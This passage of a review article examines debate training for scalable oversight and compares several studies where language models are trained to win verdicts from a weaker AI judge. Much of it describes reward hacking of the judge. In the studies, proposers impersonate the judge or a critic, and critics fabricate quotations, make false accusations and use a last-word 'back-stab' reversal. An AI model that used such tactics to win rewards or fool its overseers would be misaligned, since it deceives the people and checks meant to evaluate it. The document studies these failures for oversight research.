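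The moral dilemmas are also evidence against it. They are all the same kind of question, yet models revised their answers in anywhere from about 1% to 89% of initial disagreements, depending on the model and its opponent.

The number of opponents may explain more. In a group of three with only two options, an agent in the minority always faces two peers who agree with each other. Agents in Qian's two-member groups and in the dilemma study's pairs each had only one opponent. The accuracy figures from Hao and colleagues show how much the balance of opinion can matter. Agents in Qian's three-member groups did not change their answers more often, but they replied to one message at a time.

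Debaters may also disagree for different reasons. Batra and colleagues used copies of one model whose answers varied by chance, so a split often means that the model is unsure and should be easy to persuade. Different models can disagree because they consistently lean toward different verdicts. GPT-4.1 initially cleared the person telling the story in 79 to 85% of dilemmas, while Gemini did so in about half. These different reasons for disagreeing can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini still changed its verdict in about 89% of its disagreements with GPT-4.1, and the two ended up agreeing in roughly 60% of them.

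The studies also used different prompts. Qian told agents not to change their position merely because they had to report it. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told models to value agreement as much as being right, every model changed its verdict more often, though GPT-4.1 still did so least often.

The type of question could still affect whether a change is an improvement. Batra and colleagues report that, for Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy on hard academic questions rose 15 points over the initial vote but did not rise on any other type of question. This is plausible, because an agent can check a step in a calculation more easily than a claim about fairness. But the gain across all knowledge questions was only 1.1 points when the researchers excluded unreadable answers, and the 15-point figure may include those answers.

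The results for opinions are also uncertain, because the 220 moral trade-offs are variations on 51 scenarios and the 100 policy questions come from just 25. A fairer comparison would give the same models factual and opinion questions, with the same prompt and the same number of opponents. It would count only cases that began with a disagreement and subtract the changes of answer that occur under reflection.

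## What do debaters learn to say when they are trained to win?

In most experiments so far, researchers have told existing models to debate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei instead proposed in 2018 that developers train a model by having it debate copies of itself, with the judge's verdicts as the reward. This training changes the messages, because the model learns to write whatever wins.

Training debaters also changes what counts as success, because developers would normally use the trained model without holding a debate. Its own answers therefore matter more than the judge's verdicts. The judge can become less accurate while those answers improve, so researchers have to measure both.

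### From verdict to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several outputs for a prompt, each output gets a numerical reward, and training makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. In debate training, the reward is based on the judge's verdict or confidence, not on the judge's reasons. If critiques in bold type win more often than plain ones, training makes bold type more common, just as it makes finding real errors more common when that wins.

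Many training methods include a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. If training continues until it reaches the best trade-off between reward and penalty, the probability of a message *y* is proportional to

*π*₀(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/*β*).

Here *π*₀(*y*) is the original probability of the message, *r*(*y*) is its expected reward, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose 1% of a critic's messages falsely accuse the proposer of misreading the question, and these messages win 90% of the time, while all others win 50%. With *β* = 0.05, training multiplies the odds of a false accusation by e⁸, or about 3,000, so the share of false accusations rises from 1% to 97%. If they won only 60% of the time, their share would rise to 7%.

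Judge hacking means winning verdicts by exploiting the judge's errors instead of being right. An opponent should make this harder, because it earns a reward for exposing the trick. But the opponent trains against the same judge and may find its own tricks.

### Self-play on short stories

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used the same kind of hard story questions as Khan and colleagues. Two copies of Llama 3 8B defended assigned answers, and the judge could see only the passages of the story that they quoted. Both debaters wrote their openings simultaneously, then their rebuttals.

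The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that Arnesen and colleagues had trained on verdicts from earlier studies with human judges. Before this training, it gave badly calibrated confidence ratings and agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

The debaters first learned from existing transcripts. They then generated alternative speeches for the same side, and each speech earned the confidence that the judge was expected to have in that side at the end of the debate. Arnesen and colleagues used a variant of direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of outputs. The standard method records only which output is better. Theirs also uses the size of the difference, by setting the target probability of preferring speech *y*₀ to speech *y*₁ at

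1 / (1 + e^(−*γ*(*r*(*y*₀) − *r*(*y*₁)))).

With *γ* = 10, for example, the target is 88% for speeches that earn 0.80 and 0.60 but only 55% for speeches that earn 0.62 and 0.60, so the model learns little from a near tie.

Training made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate (p < 10⁻⁶), although the debaters' rewards never depended on the correct answer. Training consultants did not make the judge more accurate, whichever of three methods Arnesen and colleagues used to evaluate them:

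- In single consultancy, the judge hears one consultant, who defends the correct answer half the time.
- In ensembled consultancy, the judge hears a consultant for each answer separately, and the researchers average the two results.
- In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant has seen the other's.

Double consultancy closed most of the accuracy gap between single consultancy and debate. Much of debate's advantage therefore came from letting the judge compare two cases, and less from the rebuttals. But the consultants had trained only for single consultancy, so the experiment can't show what they would have learned if they had been rewarded for winning a side-by-side comparison.

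The setting also favoured the judge. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, was much more capable than the debaters, and its only disadvantage was that it couldn't read the story. Since the researchers assigned the answers, training could improve the arguments but not the debaters' choice of answer.

### A proposer, a critic and a frozen judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Zachary Kenton et al., Google DeepMind, August 2026) reports a training experiment in which the model chose its own answers. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a language model supplies the reward.

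The proposer, which the paper calls the generator, solves a competition mathematics problem. The critic writes a critique of the solution. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both debaters, and each has reasoning that neither its opponent nor the judge can see.

The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that training never changes. Working alone, it solved about 66% of the problems. The debating model started slightly below that and soon passed it.

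The researchers ran the judge eight times on each transcript. If six of the eight votes favoured the proposer, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Apart from penalties for long critiques and formatting errors, the two rewards add up to 1, so one side can raise its reward only by lowering the other's.

They compared debate with two other kinds of training. In one, the judge rewarded the proposer with no critic present. In the other, a program rewarded the proposer for matching the known correct answer, which gives a rough upper limit on what the judge's rewards could achieve. The rewards in debate and in training without a critic did not use the known answers.

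### Detecting a judge that is being hacked

A proposer that hacks the judge earns more reward without solving more problems. The judge's accuracy can hide this, as in a hypothetical set of 100 solutions at two points in training:

| | Early | Late |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct solutions accepted | 64 | 78 |
| Correct solutions rejected | 16 | 2 |
| Incorrect solutions accepted | 4 | 16 |
| Incorrect solutions rejected | 16 | 4 |
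| Proposer's average reward | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.51 | 0.29 |

The judge looks slightly more accurate only because it now accepts almost everything, the same problem that macro-F1 is meant to expose. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) exposes it too. It is

(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)),

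where *TP* is the number of correct solutions accepted, *TN* incorrect solutions rejected, *FP* incorrect solutions accepted and *FN* correct solutions rejected. A value of 1 means that every verdict is right, 0 that verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 that every verdict is wrong. It also falls when a critic persuades the judge to reject nearly everything.

The DeepMind researchers treat a falling MCC during training as evidence of hacking, but MCC also depends slightly on the share of solutions that are correct. A judge that accepts 80% of correct solutions and rejects 80% of incorrect ones has an MCC of 0.58 when 65% of the solutions are correct, and 0.54 when 75% are. A small drop could therefore just mean that the proposer is producing more correct solutions.

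### Two points more accurate, and no collapse

The table gives the highest accuracy each kind of training reached on problems that the model had not trained on.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers, but this was a gain of only two points. The difference after accuracy peaked was more important. Without a critic, accuracy and the judge's MCC fell while the reward kept rising, whereas with a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the MCC remained stable for much longer. On a task with no known answers, developers couldn't tell when to stop training, so avoiding a collapse matters more than reaching a slightly higher peak.

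When trained without a critic, the proposer learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60% of the way through, almost all did. It also wrote in an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

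These tricks work on many different problems, which may explain why the proposer learned them so readily. When the researchers cut the training set to a fifth of its size, training on correct answers generalised much worse to new problems, but the rewards from the judge were less affected. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, while mathematical skills are more specific.

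With a critic present, the proposer did not develop the impersonation habit, although it still skipped steps and sometimes called a problem flawed. The critic received more reward when the judge rejected a solution, whether or not the solution was correct. Under a prompt that told it to confirm correct solutions, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so late in training. A prompt that only told it to attack led to the same behaviour. Some of its objections were about real gaps, while others were quibbles over wording, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex.

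Debate training used a quarter of the learning rate used without a critic, because training two players at once was less stable, and only half of each batch taught the proposer to solve problems. Slower learning alone could have delayed judge hacking. But matches between earlier and later versions of the debaters suggest that both had mostly stopped improving by 40% of the way through training, and accuracy held up long after that. Training without a critic at the lower rate would show how much the pace matters.

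The two-point gain is also less certain than the statistics suggest. The paper gives a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but it counts several attempts at the same problem as independent, which the researchers acknowledge overstates the certainty. The paper combines four debate runs and three runs without a critic, and there was only one run with correct answers.

In another test, the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers. Training soon taught it to ignore this instruction, and its peak accuracy was similar to an ordinary proposer's. They call this a mild test. An instruction in a prompt is probably easier to train away than a tendency to deceive that the model learned earlier.

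### Critiques of 50 to 150 words

In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won almost every case. A proposer that almost always loses gets nearly the same low reward whether its solution is right or wrong, so it has little to learn from.

The DeepMind researchers solved this by telling the critic to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words and reducing its reward in proportion to how far it went over. Training went about equally well under all three limits. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, using bold text and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

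They attribute the critic's earlier dominance to the judge's verbosity bias, and think debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless something restricts the players. Length may be only part of the problem. A longer critique also has room for more objections, and a judge that can't refute all of them may reject the solution.

A word limit also prevents some honest critiques. A critic may need only one line to point out that a solution divides by zero, but to show that a solution counts some arrangements twice, the critic may have to define the arrangements, show where they overlap and work out the correct total. The researchers acknowledge that the limits sometimes leave too little room for explanations that could help the judge.

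Persuading the judge of the right verdict can be hard even for a critic that can identify it. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the correct answers to train the critic. It learned to classify solutions accurately when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the true verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to sway or its verdicts too noisy, which could limit debate training even when the critic is honest.

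### Giving the proposer a reply

The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge could rarely solve the problems by itself and was easier to hack. Adding a critic slowed the hacking, and letting the proposer reply to the critique slowed it further. With this rebuttal, the proposer was nearly as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and no rebuttal.

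The messages did not become more honest. The critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, using bold type and capital letters for emphasis. The proposer also used bold and capitals in its rebuttal, and accused the critic in turn. Yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than it had without the rebuttal.

This seems to conflict with Elasky and colleagues' finding that openings alone were as good as full debates when the debaters were untrained, though they do not conclude that rebuttals are useless in training. The reason may be that training had taught the DeepMind critic to make things up, which gave the proposer something to correct. Elasky's critics earned no reward for defeating a correct answer, so their openings may have contained fewer false claims.

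The judge's strength may matter more than training, since a rebuttal gave the normal judge no advantage in preliminary runs. The rebuttal also gives the proposer the last word, which could help the proposer even if the reply had no substance. The researchers could separate these explanations by showing the weak judge the same trained critiques with the real rebuttal, with a generic denial of equal length, and with no reply.

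### Critics that praised a solution before attacking it

A smaller experiment, also on competition mathematics, had a less reassuring result. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B as proposer and critic, with the weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. In the short debate, the critic replies once to the proposer's solution. In the long debate, the proposer then answers, and the critic speaks again.

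With the Llama judge, debate produced a more accurate proposer than consultancy did, but a less accurate one than training on the correct answers. However, the judge got worse after the first 50 steps of training on the long version, increasingly rejecting correct solutions.

The critic had learned to attack every solution in strong, emotional language, for instance calling it incomplete or below the standard of a proof. In the long version, it often first said the solution appeared correct, then declared it wrong in its final message, when the proposer could no longer respond. Wells and colleagues call this the back-stab strategy. When they used Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge as well, it also came to reject more correct solutions, but the increase was slower and smaller.

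The proposer could still improve because its training depended on relative rewards. For each problem, the researchers generated eight debates and subtracted the proposer's average reward from each of its eight rewards. Suppose four of its solutions are correct and four are incorrect. Early in training, the judge might give the correct ones 0.9 and the incorrect ones 0.3. The average is 0.6, so the correct solutions score 0.3 above it and training favors them. After the critic has learned to hack the judge, the scores might be 0.10 and 0.02. The judge now rejects almost everything, but the correct solutions are still 0.04 above the average, so training still favors them, though more weakly.

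The proposer can learn only because the critic's attacks work better on some solutions than on others. Accuracy can therefore keep rising for a while after the judge has become unreliable. In a run without known answers, the developers would see neither the rise in accuracy nor the judge's unreliability.

Wells and colleagues blame the spurious critiques on the rules, under which the critic gains nothing from honesty and always speaks last. They suggest having both sides write their final statements at the same time, or penalising the critic when the proposer shows that an objection is spurious. That penalty would still require someone to decide whether the objection is spurious, and if the judge decides, the critic may be able to win the judge over in the same way. Elasky and colleagues recommend rewarding objections that others can test, instead of disagreement in general.

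The results shown come from one run per condition on a single dataset. Wells and colleagues also spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts, so they don't claim to have shown that debate is the better method.

### Choosing the best of many messages

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) imitates training without changing any model. Dewi Gould and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to a problem, 50 critiques of each solution, and up to 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge estimated the probability that each solution was correct. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if either side picked its most successful message from a sample.

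If a pool contains *N* messages ranked from worst to best, the probability that a sample of *n*, drawn with replacement, has the message of rank *i* as its best is

(*i*/*N*)^*n* − ((*i* − 1)/*N*)^*n*.

In a pool of 50 messages, a single draw picks the top message 2% of the time, while the best of ten draws is the top message 18% of the time. Taking the best of more draws simulates stronger training, but it can only select messages that the original model already writes.

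The 28 questions were programming problems, formal proofs in the Lean language and grid puzzles. When the researchers selected solutions using the judge alone, accuracy on the puzzles rose by about 20 points, but accuracy on the programming problems fell as the judge's scores rose. Adding a critic removed this decline. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs.

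Selecting the critic's most successful messages made almost no difference to average accuracy compared with using an ordinary critic. Arcadia Alignment doesn't rule out a small benefit, because heavier selection leaves fewer messages and makes the estimates noisier. According to a follow-up comment on the write-up, part of the reason is that an ordinary critic's score is already an average over many critiques of the same solution. This averaging had a large effect by itself, and picking the harshest critique usually added little more.

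Selection did help on five of the ten programming problems, apparently because the best critiques found numerical counterexamples. One problem concerns a random walk on a tree. The walker starts at the centre, moves to a random neighbour at each step, and stops once it has visited every point. For a tree with *N* arms of length *M*, the proposed program gave the average number of steps as

*N* × *M* × (*N* × *M* + *N* − 1).

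With two arms of length 1, this gives 6. In a weak critique, the critic tried this case, also got 6, and found no error. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. In a stronger critique, the critic said the right answer was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

The right answer is 5. The walker's first step takes it to one end. Each trip back to the centre and out again takes two steps and reaches the other end half the time, so the walker needs two trips on average, or four more steps. The stronger critique was right that the formula fails but gave a wrong number as proof. The judge, which had to answer with a single word and no reasoning, rewarded it fully. Training on such verdicts would encourage critics to give counterexamples that sound definite, whether or not they have calculated them properly.

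On another problem, even the most successful critique had no working counterexample. In it, the critic claimed that the program failed on a specific case, worked through that case and found that the program gave the right result. Selection lowered accuracy on this problem. The judge could reward real counterexamples only on problems where the critic could find them.

### Which differences could explain the results?

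The three experiments differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Google DeepMind | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Weaker judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.6-35B and others |
| Tasks | Hard mathematics | Easier mathematics | Programs, puzzles and proofs |
| Optimisation | Training | Training | Best of *N* |
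| Length of critiques | 50 to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens | One to three paragraphs |
| Effect of adding a critic | Judge stays accurate for longer | Judge rejects more correct solutions | Less overfitting on programs and proofs |

The length limit is the best-supported explanation for the difference between the two training experiments, because the critics in DeepMind's experiment also dominated when they had no limit. A limit of 768 tokens leaves room for several hundred words of attack. However, the DeepMind paper gives no detailed results for its runs without a limit.

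The difficulty of the problems may also matter. If 90% of solutions are correct, a critic that objects only to wrong ones can win just 10% of its cases, so it has a strong incentive to invent errors. An honest critic can win 35% when 65% of solutions are correct. The DeepMind researchers point out that Qwen already solved most of the problems used by Wells and colleagues before training, while their own model had much more to learn. They also suggest that the 768-token limit artificially restricted the proposer.

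DeepMind's critic also had the last word in the main experiment, with much less damage, so speaking last does not explain the difference by itself. Speaking last may be more harmful when the critic has already spoken once and can reverse its position, as in the back-stab strategy.

Results also conflict on whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary critic was enough, while in preliminary DeepMind runs a frozen critic did no better than having none. The difference may come from how the proposer was optimized. Best-of-*N* selection treats each problem separately, so the proposer can't carry a trick from one problem to the next. Over many steps of training, it can learn what a frozen critic always misses. Training one proposer against a frozen critic and another against a learning critic, with everything else the same, would test this explanation.

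### Training against a jury

One defence is to use more judges. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, by Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, starts from the Condorcet jury theorem. Under this theorem, adding judges makes the group's decision more accurate if each judge is right at least half the time and their errors are independent.

DeepMind's eight votes come from the same model, so they are not a jury in this sense. Suppose a trick makes the judge accept a wrong solution 90% of the time. Averaging eight votes reduces the standard deviation of the reward from about 0.30 to 0.11, but the average reward is still 0.90. The steadier reward may even make the trick easier to learn in training.

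A jury of different models would be harder to hack if the models had different weaknesses. If there were 1,000 possible tricks, each with a 5% chance of working on any given judge, a debater facing one judge would have about 50 that work. With three judges and a majority vote, about seven would fool at least two of them. With seven judges, the expected number that fool a majority falls to 0.2. These figures assume that the weaknesses are independent. If ten of the tricks worked on every language model because the models learned from similar text, those ten would work on a jury of any size.

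Training rewards messages that exploit these shared weaknesses, since messages that fool only one judge earn less. The judges on a jury might therefore make nearly independent errors on ordinary debates but the same errors on debates between trained models, so the jury's accuracy before the debaters are trained would be a poor guide to its accuracy afterward. In the voting experiments described earlier, panels of copies could not correct an error they shared, but the debaters had not trained against the panel. None of these training experiments used several different models as a jury.

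*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) addresses the problem through the rules of debate. It assumes that a person answers at most a fraction *ε* of questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which. One debater, Alice, tries to convince the judge of a statement, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. The protocol lets Bob change some of the person's answers in whatever way hurts Alice most. Only an argument that is robust, in the sense Chen and colleagues use for tasks, could withstand these changes.

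The fraction *ε* applies only to questions from a particular distribution, and trained debaters may not stay within it. Like the liar who knows which steps the judge overlooks, they could learn to steer the debate towards questions that people get wrong. Developers would have to keep measuring the error rate on the questions that come up during training, using correct answers that don't come from the judge.
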